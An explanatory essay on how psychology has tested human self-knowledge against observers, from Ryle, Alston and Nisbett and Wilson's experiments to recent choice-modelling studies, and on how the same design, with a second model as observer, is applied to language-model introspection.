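# What research on human self-knowledge implies for testing introspection in language models against an observer

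## What does it mean to test self-knowledge against an observer?

Self-knowledge, in the broad sense common in psychology, is what people know about themselves, including what they feel and want, why they did something, what they will do next, and what sort of person they are. One way to test it is to ask a person a question about themselves, ask someone else the same question about that person, and check both answers against an independent record. Psychologists have done this for decades, and more recently researchers have run the same comparison on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

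Someone looking for a flat to rent makes a long series of choices between listings that differ in rent, size and distance from work. Afterwards she says that rent mattered most to her and size hardly at all. A stranger who knows what was in the listings guesses that she cared mainly about the commute. Her choices might show which of them is more accurate. If she kept passing over cheap flats for bigger ones, then size mattered, even if she believes it didn't. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this approach in five studies. Participants made choices and reported how they thought they had made them, and the researchers used computational modeling to infer the actual process from the choices. The method allows for different strategies, such as weighing every attribute or looking only at the rent. The researchers also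 compared the participants' accuracy with that of informed outsiders.

The flat-hunter in this example is the *target*, the person the questions are about. Her account is the *self-report*, and the stranger is the *observer*. The pattern in her choices is the *criterion*, the independent measure of the truth used to score both answers. If her account is closer to the criterion than the stranger's guess is, the difference is her *self-advantage*.

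### Why a right answer is not enough

Her explanation could be correct even if she didn't look inward to find her reasons. Most renters care about rent, so she could have got to the right answer by thinking about what renters usually want. Or she could have remembered which flats she picked and inferred her reasons from those choices. A stranger with the same facts could reason in either way.

Her answer would be special only if she had *privileged access*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) uses the phrase for two claims, that self-knowledge is more secure than other knowledge and that people sometimes get it by a method that works only on oneself. Some philosophers use separate words for the two. Winokur (2022), in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, keeps "privileged" for the greater security and calls the exclusive method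 "peculiar". Tests of language models are usually concerned with the method, and privileged access here means a way of learning about one's own states that is not open to anyone else. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

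Whether someone is right about their own mind is a separate question from how they formed the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. The therapist is mistaken. Had he been right, Kate's belief about her own mind would have been true, but she would still have relied on his word for it. A hypochondriac, by contrast, has access to his own sensations that nobody else has, and still gets them wrong.

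The test needs an observer because nobody can watch how a person arrives at a belief about herself. In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) remarked that we are almost totally ignorant of the causal steps, if any, that lead to such beliefs. Testing her accuracy doesn't reveal those steps either, but comparing her with an observer shows how accurate someone can be without privileged access. If the stranger does as well as the flat-hunter, the flat-hunter's correct answer gives no reason to think she used privileged access. If the flat-hunter does better, privileged access is one possible explanation among others.

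### Ryle's doubt and Alston's list

The main rival explanation is that she has more evidence about herself, an idea that goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle opposed the view, which he traced to Descartes, that the mind is constantly aware of its own workings and can inspect them at will. He thought ordinary mistakes were enough to refute it. People deceive themselves about their motives, and they sincerely deny being irritated when they plainly are. Such errors would be impossible if the mind were always aware of its own workings. Ryle also doubted that anyone can attend to a thought and to having that thought at the same time, and argued that much of what we call introspection is memory of what happened a moment ago.

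Ryle rejected privileged access and held that we find out about ourselves much as we find out about other people. A teacher learns that a pupil is lazy by following his work, noting his excuses and comparing him with others. The pupil can judge his own laziness in the same way. He has more evidence than the teacher, because he hears all his own excuses and the remarks he makes silently to himself, but it is hard for him to stay neutral. An acquaintance can likewise spot a man's conceit from a few boastful anecdotes, though the man himself may never notice it. So for Ryle, knowing oneself differs from knowing others only in degree, in how much evidence one has, and the differences do not all favor the self.

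An obvious reply is that nobody consults their own behavior to find out whether they are in pain. The *Self-Knowledge* entry on Encyclopedia.com repeats an old joke about behaviorists, who equated mind with behavior. One greets another with "You feel fine! How do I feel?" Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* gives the example of an itch. I find out about yours from your scratching, your insect bite or your testimony, but I need none of those to know about mine. This seems right for itches and pains. It is much less clear for the things Ryle mostly discussed, like laziness, vanity and motives, which are closer to what people are asked about in the psychological experiments.

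Ryle's position also suggests an experiment. If the target is ahead only because she has seen more of her own behavior, her self-advantage should shrink as the observer sees more of it too, whereas if she has privileged access, some of the advantage should remain. Silent remarks are hard to classify in this test. Ryle counted them as extra evidence of the ordinary kind, because the pupil could have made them aloud. A defender of privileged access can answer that the pupil did not, so nobody else heard them.

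Alston asked a different question: what exactly are the two sides disagreeing about? Reading through the literature, he found six kinds of privileged access to one's current mental states:

- Infallibility: what you believe about them cannot be wrong.
- Omniscience: none of them can escape you.
- Indubitability: nobody can have grounds for doubting your beliefs about them.
- Incorrigibility: nobody else can show that you are mistaken.
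- Self-warrant: you are always justified in what you believe about them, even when it is false.
- Truth-sufficiency: you are always justified in believing the truth about them.

Each kind has stricter and weaker versions, ranging from claims that hold as a matter of logic to claims that hold for the most part or in normal conditions. Alston ended up with 34 versions. A more modest claim than the strict versions is that people's reports of their own states are, as a matter of fact, more reliable than other people's estimates.

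The list is useful because evidence against one version can leave the others unaffected. Alston gives the example of an overprotective mother who sincerely believes that she keeps her daughter at home for the girl's safety, when in fact she fears a rival. One such case refutes infallibility about desires, but it is only weak evidence against the modest claim, which allows for many errors as long as other people make more. Alston complained that critics of privileged access regularly refuted a strong version and assumed they had refuted the whole idea. An experiment that compares average accuracy tests the modest claim, so finding that self-reports are more accurate than the observer would not support anything like infallibility.

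### Three kinds of self-report

Researchers can ask people to explain a choice, predict their behavior or rate their own traits. These tests differ mostly in where the criterion comes from and how far one can trust it.

The criterion for an explanation is whatever actually caused the choice. Researchers can test for a cause by changing one thing for half of the participants and seeing whether the choices change. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used this approach in 1977, when they asked whether people could name the causes any better than outsiders could. It gives firm evidence of what caused the group's choices, but an individual might be an exception. Researchers can instead fit a model to each person's choices, as in the flat example. This gives an answer for the individual, but that answer is only as good as the model.

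Predictions are easier to check because one can observe what happens. In research described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people predicted whether they would donate to charity, vote in an upcoming election or cooperate with a partner in an experiment, and how likely their peers were to do so. The researchers then put an equivalent group in the real situation and counted how many did.

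Self-knowledge of traits is hard to test because no single event shows whether a person is anxious or funny. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire separates internal traits, such as anxiety and optimism, from overt ones, such as being funny or assertive. For overt traits, a researcher can record behavior or collect the opinions of people who know the person. Those opinions are a risky criterion if the observer being tested is also a friend, because friends may share a mistaken impression and the observer would get credit for agreeing with it. Internal traits are even harder to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that even a brain scan can identify pain only because somebody first matched scans to what people said they felt, so the criterion rests partly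 on the kind of self-report being tested.

### How a language model can be target or observer

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it writes by adding one predicted piece after another. Developers train it on very large amounts of text. A *prompt* is the text a user gives it, usually a question or an instruction. *Finetuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which changes how the model behaves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers these standard definitions at textbook length.

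Such a model will readily answer questions about itself, and *Self-Interpretability* (2025) proposes asking it directly, in addition to running behavioral experiments and examining its internals. The paper is optimistic partly because research on how people choose flats shows that humans can sometimes explain their own decisions accurately. The criterion for checking a self-report is often easier to obtain for models than for people. To check a model's prediction of how it would respond to a prompt, researchers give it the prompt in a separate conversation and compare the response with the prediction.

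Models, like people, can still answer questions about themselves correctly without introspecting, and the problem is worse for models because they have read so much. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives some examples. A model that correctly names itself as GPT-4o probably learned this from its training or the prompt. A model that gets negative feedback on many multiplication problems may report that it is bad at multiplication, but another model could reach the same conclusion about it from the same feedback.

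A second model can therefore play the observer. In the simplest arrangement, it reads what the first model read and wrote, then answers the same question. Aoki and colleagues describe a case in which a model that seemed to introspect was apparently judging its own prose. An earlier study had found that the model could correctly report its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But when later researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, and for a "factual" sentence a low one, across the range of actual settings. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature just as well.

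The stronger setup uses a *trained observer*, meaning that researchers finetune the second model on examples of the first one's behavior before asking it to predict more. Binder and colleagues use this setup in their main test. It is close to the experiment that Ryle's view suggests, in which the observer has studied the target's record at length. Van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence for privileged access in models to be mixed so far, and think that the capacity, if it exists, is narrow and unreliable.

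### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the percentage of answers that match the criterion. If a self-report is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the observer on 60, the self-advantage is ten percentage points. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often someone would be right by always guessing the most common answer. Suppose a model asked to continue number sequences gives an even number 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues note that anyone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about a particular sequence. They count a model's self-prediction as a failure unless it beats that baseline.

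When the answers are amounts, such as how often someone will go to the gym, two different things can go right or wrong. *Level accuracy* is how close the predictions come on average to the true rate. *Correlational accuracy* is how well they track who does more and who does less, or when one person does more or less. Here are invented figures for four people over a month:

| | Actual visits | Own prediction | Observer's prediction |
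|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Carla | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Dan | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The observer has much better level accuracy, because its average is exactly right and the four people predict twice as many visits as they make. But the four people's predictions rank them in the correct order, while the observer can't tell who goes most.

The usual measure of this second kind of success is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It runs from −1 (the predictions rise exactly as the true values fall) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (they rise together along a straight line). To calculate it, take each prediction's distance from the average prediction and multiply it by the matching true value's distance from the true average. Then add up the products and scale the sum so that it cannot go beyond 1 in either direction:

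*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

Here *x* is a prediction, *y* is the true value, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The actual visits differ from their average by −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the self-predictions differ from their own average by the same amounts. The products add up to 20 and the scaling term is also 20, so *r* is 1. The observer's predictions differ from their average by 1, −1, −1 and 1. The products are now −3, 1, −1 and 3, which add up to 0, so *r* is 0. Adding five visits to everyone's prediction would not change *r*, so predictions can correlate highly with the true values and still be consistently much too high.

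*Unskilled and optimistic* found this split in competitive bridge players. They knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias, but they still predicted better results than they went on to get, even with accurate feedback after every session. A study's design also limits which kind of accuracy it can detect. When one group predicts and an equivalent group acts, as in the research on donating and voting, the comparison can show that self-predictions run too high, but not whether the people who expected to donate are the ones who would have done so.

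## Do people explain their choices better than an observer could?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people usually explain their choices no better than a stranger could. They thought people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their view, when people are asked why they picked one thing over another, they work out what would plausibly lead someone to pick it, and a stranger can do that too.

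Part of the argument came from experiments that succeeded in changing how people behaved, even though the participants rarely named what had changed them. In one experiment, Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo at bedtime. They told some that the pill would make them alert and speed up their heart, expecting these people to blame the pill for their restlessness instead of their worries, and so fall asleep sooner. This group reported falling asleep 28% faster than on nights without the pill, while insomniacs who expected the pill to relax them took 42% longer. When asked why, the faster sleepers said that an exam was over, or that trouble with a girlfriend was clearing up. Nearly all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it. The experimenters' theory of why the pill worked may have been wrong, but what they told participants about it did affect their sleep, and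 the participants left it out of their explanations.

### Stockings and detergents

Experiments like this relied on deception, which might mislead people in ways that ordinary life doesn't. Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran a series of small studies on more routine judgments. In the best known, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it. In another study, 378 people judging four different nightgowns also tended to prefer those on the right. The researchers found the position effect by accident while trying to study the effect of smell.

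However, position may not have caused the choices. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) object that Nisbett and Wilson assumed it did. A commentary printed with their review suggests that people may instead have judged the stockings one after another from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers hold off on the early items in favor of later ones. If so, a shopper who denies that position influenced her is arguably correct, though she still hasn't identified what did.

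*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about the stockings study, argues more broadly that critics of introspection ask people what caused a decision, when introspection is properly about the process of deciding. It also argues that these critics confuse introspecting with reasoning or looking back. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded some of this. They wrote that showing people could never be accurate would require interrupting the process as it happened, telling people to attend to it and coaching them in introspection. Their own claim was about answers given seconds or minutes afterwards, which is how people normally explain themselves.

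The stockings study had no observers, so it is of little use for comparing people's explanations with an observer's. A study of word associations did include observers. Its 81 students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to steer later answers. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these cues raised the share of students giving the target word, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

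Any one of those students could have been right. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" after the cue and 10 in 100 would have said it anyway, only about half of the answers are due to the cue, and the student whose mother uses Tide may be one of those who would have said it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson therefore assessed the students' reports as a group. When asked directly, about a third of the students said that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of how many the cue had influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, no students reported the effect that the cue had produced, and for others, far more students reported an effect than could have experienced one.

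The researchers also described the study to people who had not taken part and asked them how likely each cue was to affect the answers. These observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports. The guesses and the reports each had a slightly negative correlation with the actual effects.

People can also report influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, some without a passage about the messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect when they were shown it later. Wilson and Nisbett (1978) reported four experiments in which people made both kinds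 of error, overlooking factors with substantial effects and crediting factors with little or none.

### Five facts about a job applicant

The most direct comparison with observers came from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long portfolio about another woman who was applying to work as a counselor at a crisis center. It included a letter of recommendation and a detailed report of her interview. The researchers varied five facts independently, so that a reader might get any combination of them:

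- The applicant was very attractive, or the portfolio did not mention her looks.
- She had superb academic credentials, or the portfolio did not mention them.
- She had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or there was no such incident.
- She had been in a serious car accident, or there was no mention of one.
- The reader expected to meet her, or expected to meet a different applicant.

The readers then judged how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was, and how flexible she would be with clients. Afterwards they rated how each fact had influenced each judgment, on a seven-point scale from greatly increasing it to greatly decreasing it.

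The observers got one-line questions and never saw a portfolio. One question asked how knowing that someone was quite physically attractive would affect how much they liked that person. So the observers were predicting their own reactions, on the assumption that readers of the portfolio would react the same way.

The criterion was the actual effect of each fact. For instance, the researchers calculated the effect of the coffee spill on liking as the average liking among readers whose applicant had spilled coffee minus the average among readers whose applicant had not. Each judgment had three lists of five numbers: the actual effects of the five facts, the average effects readers reported, and the average effects observers predicted. Correlating the lists shows whether people could tell which facts had raised a judgment most and which had lowered it.

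| Judgment | Readers' reports with observers' predictions | Readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

On intelligence, the observers' predictions correlated .98 with the actual effects, so the observers were at least as accurate as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson give no observer figures for the other judgments, but say the observers' predictions were highly similar to the readers' answers.

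Nisbett and Wilson had expected this pattern. Everyone in the culture knows that good grades are a sign of intelligence and that a spilled cup of coffee is not. The influences on how much we like someone are less obvious, and some are strange. Earlier research had found, for example, that people give more favorable ratings to someone they expect to meet.

The intelligence result is weak evidence about privileged access, because the observers scored .98 and the readers could hardly have done better. The other three judgments are a better test because the shared assumptions were wrong about them. A reader who could detect what had influenced her could have done much better than an observer who had not even seen the portfolio, but on average the readers did no better.

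### Where the explanations come from

People explain their choices fluently, and Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they do so by consulting causal theories, or beliefs about what usually leads to what, rather than by looking inward. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping when the light changes. Others are part of a culture's common sense, like the belief that flowers please the recipient. Others come from experience, as when a golfer has noticed that he is grouchy whenever he plays badly. If no theory is available, people can look for a cause that resembles the effect or has similar associations.

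Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, come up with the obvious answer, and quickly checked that his six worst enemies had not been there. The check uses private information, so an observer might not be able to make it. But it doesn't require the man to see how the people at the party produced his enjoyment.

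This *shared causal theory* account explains why the readers and the observers agreed so closely even when both were wrong. It is also consistent with people being right much of the time. For example, if a stranger hits someone, that person will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. Nisbett and Wilson thought reports should be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and when few other plausible causes compete with it. They expected people to do especially badly with what they called the mechanics of judgment, such as the order in which people see things, because it seems absurd that a nightgown's place in a row could affect its quality.

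A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier shows how people can give a correct report without introspection. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, but few people thought of this until Maier casually set a cord in motion. Most then solved the problem within a minute, but slightly fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the real one, a weight twirling on a cord, which by itself helped nobody. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not. Since everyone who saw the useless hint wrongly credited it, the people who correctly named the real hint may also have been picking the most plausible candidate.

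### Bem's argument and a stricter definition of awareness

The psychologist Daryl Bem had used observers to make a similar point ten years earlier. According to his self-perception theory, people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as someone else would. Bem wrote in 1967 that if participants' reports match those of observers, we needn't assume that the participants are drawing on "a fount of privileged knowledge". He was arguing for the simpler explanation, and whether that justifies ruling out introspection is a separate question.

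Bem and McConnell later found that people can fail to notice even a change in their own opinions. Students wrote essays against their own views, feeling that they had chosen to do so, and their attitudes shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions, while students in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

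Bem disagrees with Nisbett and Wilson about where self-reports come from. In Bem's account, people learn about themselves by observation, so they need behavior to observe and could improve as they see more of it. Nisbett and Wilson think people apply a causal theory, which requires only a description of the situation. That is all the observers had in the job-applicant experiment.

Psychologists had treated a correct report as evidence of awareness. Because of the tie in that experiment, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a new definition, under which awareness requires a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who have a general description of the situation and the response. This report calls that greater accuracy a self-advantage.

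Nisbett and Wilson applied the idea to studies that seemed to contradict them. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had made long series of judgments and then said how much weight they gave to each indicator, such as a stock's earnings ratio. Their answers at least partly matched the weights researchers calculated from those judgments. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these professionals had been taught how to weigh the indicators and could have stated the rules before making any judgments. A proper test, they said, would measure how much a stockbroker's report about himself adds to predictions based on his training or on his beliefs about how other brokers decide. Psychologists call this addition *incremental validity*.

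Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have a great deal of private knowledge about their personal history, what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. They called this knowledge content. They denied that people have access to process, meaning how all this produces a judgment. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. But that doesn't explain how he recalled his uncle's name.

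People can sometimes report on themselves more accurately than an observer could because they know private content, such as their own feelings and what they were attending to. A man may know that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back. An eighteen-year-old may know that loud music improves a party when a forty-year-old observer would assume the opposite. Anyone may know that they weren't paying attention to something. Nisbett and Wilson thought such cases would be fairly rare and that none showed access to mental processes.

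### Were the tests fair?

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that this made the theory impossible to refute. Its defenders could treat a wrong report as evidence that people lack access to process, and explain a right one by saying that the person had applied a correct theory or was reporting content. I think the objection is overstated for the job-applicant experiment, because Nisbett and Bellows predicted both which judgment people would report accurately and that observers would match them, and either prediction could have failed. The objection is stronger against the theory as a whole. If people explained their own choices better than observers did, a defender could still attribute the advantage to content, since nobody had drawn a firm line between content and process.

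The choice of cases was another problem, as the authors admitted. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons. They added that they were bad at finding them, since most factors they expected to matter had no effect and many they expected to be irrelevant mattered. As observers, the psychologists did no better than their participants. Because the cases were selected this way, they can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life. This is less of a problem for the comparison with observers, because privileged access ought to help in hard cases.

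The correlations in the job-applicant experiment are also imprecise, because each rests on only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact about the applicant. With five pairs, a correlation must reach about .88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the readers' agreement with the observers on sympathy and flexibility falls short of that. If we treat the five facts as a sample of all those that might have influenced the readers, the .11 for flexibility is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.86 to .90. Recruiting more readers would make each average more exact but would not add more pairs. Five pairs are too few to support Nisbett and Wilson's description of the readers' accuracy on these judgments as "literally nil".

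Averaging can also hide accurate self-reports. Suppose the coffee spill makes one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both say so. The average effect and the average report are both zero, so you can't tell from the averages that each woman knew how the spill had affected her. Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each reader's reports with her own ratings. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), readers who said that a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on that item. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller took them as clear evidence of introspective access.

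That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Each reader saw only one version of the portfolio, so nobody knows how she would have rated the applicant without the coffee spill. A reader who gave a high rating might simply have inferred that the facts in front of her had helped, as Bem would have expected. The reanalysis shows that the averages hid something about individuals, but it did not test whether an observer who knew a reader's ratings would have guessed just as well.

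Several critics thought it unfair to ask people for causes in an experiment where each person sees only one version. Even the researchers could find the effect of the coffee spill only by comparing people who had read about it with people who had not. MacCoun reports that Nisbett and Lee Ross answered this in 1980 by arguing that we meet a warm instructor or a cold one, never two who are identical except for warmth, so "life itself has a between design". And if people do see many versions, they can work out their reasons by watching their own responses, which an observer could also do. Both the objection and the answer seem right to me. The single-version design is a reasonable test of how well people explain themselves in ordinary circumstances, but a poor test of what they could detect if they saw more than one version.

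Participants may also have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argued that analyzing such pressures, which psychologists call demand characteristics, undermines the data. They also considered the similarity between participants' and observers' explanations a confounded test of access. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged part of the problem, noting that a shopper might deny the effect of an item's position to avoid looking silly, and that a student asked about a passage in a novel might take the question as a hint that the passage mattered.

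### Comparing individuals with observers

Later researchers tried to answer these objections by having each person make many judgments, so they could check her explanation against her own judgments instead of a group average.

In 1980, Peter White had participants rate how much they would like 32 fictitious people. One group reported what had influenced them after each rating, and another group reported a week later. White assumed that by then they would have forgotten how they made the judgments but would still have their causal theories. The immediate reports were more accurate on three of five traits, but the difference disappeared when he averaged across people as Nisbett had done. White called this a refutation in his title. Sprangers and colleagues, in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987), reanalyzed his data and found no evidence that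 memory of the process made reports more accurate. Their own version of the experiment, with 51 undergraduates, did not support his hypothesis either.

Wright and Rip (1981) used observers who knew the participants well. According to MacCoun, 140 high school juniors and their parents each ranked 32 hypothetical colleges that differed on five features. They then rated the features according to their own rankings and estimated how the other two family members would rate them. The self-reports were significantly more accurate than the relatives' estimates and accounted for 40% more of the variance, though some people were much more accurate than others. In a second experiment, the researchers led some participants to rely on features that people usually ignore. Participants encouraged to remember accurately still did better than observers.

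This is a real self-advantage, even over relatives who had known the target for years. But the relatives had not seen the target's rankings, whereas she could have noticed that she kept putting the cheap colleges at the top. Her advantage might come from privileged access or from having watched herself choose.

Kraut and Lewis (1982) measured incremental validity, much as Nisbett and Wilson had recommended. They warned participants beforehand that they would have to say what influenced their judgments. The reported influences correlated .42 with the actual ones. When Kraut and Lewis statistically removed what observers' expectations could already predict, the correlation fell to .15, which was weak but reliable. By Nisbett and Wilson's rule, the participants had some awareness. But a stranger could have achieved most of their accuracy through common sense, and the rest could have come from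 knowing their own tastes as easily as from observing how they made their judgments.

People showed less self-knowledge when they tried to explain their moods. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women said how much each influence had mattered. Their answers differed greatly from the weights the researchers calculated from the daily records, and were almost identical to observers' answers. One weakness is that daily records show only what correlates with mood, which may not be what causes it. Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982) avoided this problem by asking people what *predicted* their mood, and got similar results.

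Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what is still in short-term memory, and can report later only on what they stored. White's more accurate group answered after every rating, while the women in the mood study looked back over two months. Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become worse and more stereotyped with time, because people forget which possible causes were present. But they thought people based even immediate reports on which causes seemed plausible.

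MacCoun tried to separate these possibilities by giving observers the evidence that the relatives in Wright and Rip's study had lacked. In his experiment with 146 students, some rated 32 fictitious people who differed in sex, intelligence, attractiveness, extraversion and politics, while others observed. Some raters thought aloud, some were told to attend closely to how they were judging, and the rest had no special instructions. They reported how much each trait had influenced the ratings, either immediately or about a week later. Each observer was paired with one rater, read the same descriptions in the same order, and saw and heard that person's ratings.

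Accuracy averaged .35, well above chance, and did not differ significantly between raters and observers, between immediate and delayed reports, or between the three kinds of instruction. This is limited evidence that raters and observers were equally accurate, because the groups had only 5 to 11 people each and every accuracy score again depended on just five traits. People also had fairly good theories about these traits, since students unsurprisingly liked attractive and outgoing people more. MacCoun suggested using traits with known but counterintuitive effects, so that people could not report accurately by relying on a correct theory instead of introspection.

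Little came of such proposals for a long time. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) report that the debate soon stalled, with "multiple layers of inconclusiveness", and that psychologists kept citing the 1977 article while hardly anyone tried to improve its methods.

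## What changes when the observer sees every choice?

MacCoun let observers see what the raters saw and every rating they gave, but his groups were too small to detect a modest self-advantage. More than forty years later, the five studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* applied the same idea to 1,144 people.

In two of the studies, people chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In another, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked at the end, so their choices had a small consequence. Each screen showed two options in a table with nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby, or a film's plot, dialogue and cinematography. Participants could not answer for the first seven seconds. Each person made 100 such choices, in a format that *Self-Interpretability* adapted for language models.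 The researchers then asked people how much they had cared about each attribute and which strategies they had used.

### Working out how someone chose

Before scoring any reports, Morris and colleagues had to infer from the choices alone how each person had made them. The textbook method is a weighted sum. The chooser scores a home on every attribute from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by how much that attribute matters to her, and adds up the results:

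*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Here *x* is a score, *w* is a weight between −1 and 1, and *V* is the home's overall value. People don't pick the higher-valued home every time, so the model gives a probability of choosing home A over home B:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*[*V*(A) − *V*(B)]))

The number *b* stands for consistency. At *b* = 0 the person picks at random, and when *b* is large she almost always picks the home she values more.

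People often simplify this calculation, and the researchers allowed for three common shortcuts:

- Going by a single attribute and ignoring the rest.
- Giving equal weight to every attribute one cares about.
- Noting only which home is better on each attribute, and not by how much.

People can combine the last shortcut with either of the others, so with the plain weighted sum there are six possible methods.

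The method used to combine attributes can change the choice even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a woman comparing two flats gives size a weight of .8, kitchen .3 and quiet .2. Flat A scores .6, .2 and .3 on these attributes, and flat B scores .5, .9 and .8. The weighted sum is .60 for A and .83 for B, so she should take B. But if she notes only which flat is better on each attribute, she takes A, because A is better on size, which has a weight of .8, while B is better on kitchen and quiet, which have a combined weight of .5.

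Older studies assumed that everyone used the weighted sum. A researcher who assumed this about her would conclude that size mattered to her far more than it did, and would mark her accurate report as wrong. This could have happened often, because the weighted sum best described only 40% of participants.

To identify someone's method, the researchers calculated how probable her 100 choices were under each of the six methods, averaging over the weights that the method allows. A flexible method could produce many patterns of choices, so it gives any particular pattern a lower probability and is rated above a stricter method only if it fits the choices clearly better. The researchers also estimated the weights under each method, then averaged these estimates, counting the more probable methods more heavily.

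The researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the choosers. This shows that the procedure works for anyone who chooses in one of the six ways, but not that real people choose in those ways. The researchers also assumed that nobody changed weights or methods partway through, though their checks suggested that this was roughly true.

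### Deciders against paid observers

The researchers tested whether observers could report as accurately as the original participants, the deciders, by relying on common sense and watching the choices. They recruited observers for one of the home studies and for the film study, and paired each with a randomly chosen decider. The observer saw the decider's 100 pairs of options, waited the same seven seconds, learned which option the decider had picked and had to click on it too. The observer then answered the same questions about the decider.

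Observers knew their task from the start and earned a bonus that grew with their accuracy. Deciders got no such bonus and did not know they would have to report on their choices. Both differences should have favored the observers.

For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The observers' averages in this table are the deciders' averages minus the published differences.

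| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders' mean correlation | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Deciders' mean correlation, leaving out people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Observers' mean correlation | about .63 | no observers | about .32 |
| Deciders who named exactly the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The self-advantage was .17 for homes and .25 for films. For homes, deciders' reports explained twice as much of the variance in the fitted weights as observers' reports did, and for films they explained five times as much. The ratio for films is so large partly because the observers did badly on them. Nine pairs of numbers are too few to measure any one person's accuracy well, but these averages cover more than 200 people in each group.

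About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and most of them could name it, which was enough for a perfect score of 1. Leaving these people out lowers the averages only slightly, but the format of the task may have encouraged them to rely on one attribute. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, argue that requiring more than 100 choices, as many older studies did, pushes people towards one-attribute strategies they might not normally use. They had 239 people make only 14 choices, each among three homes for sale, and found an average correlation of about .54 between stated and fitted weights.

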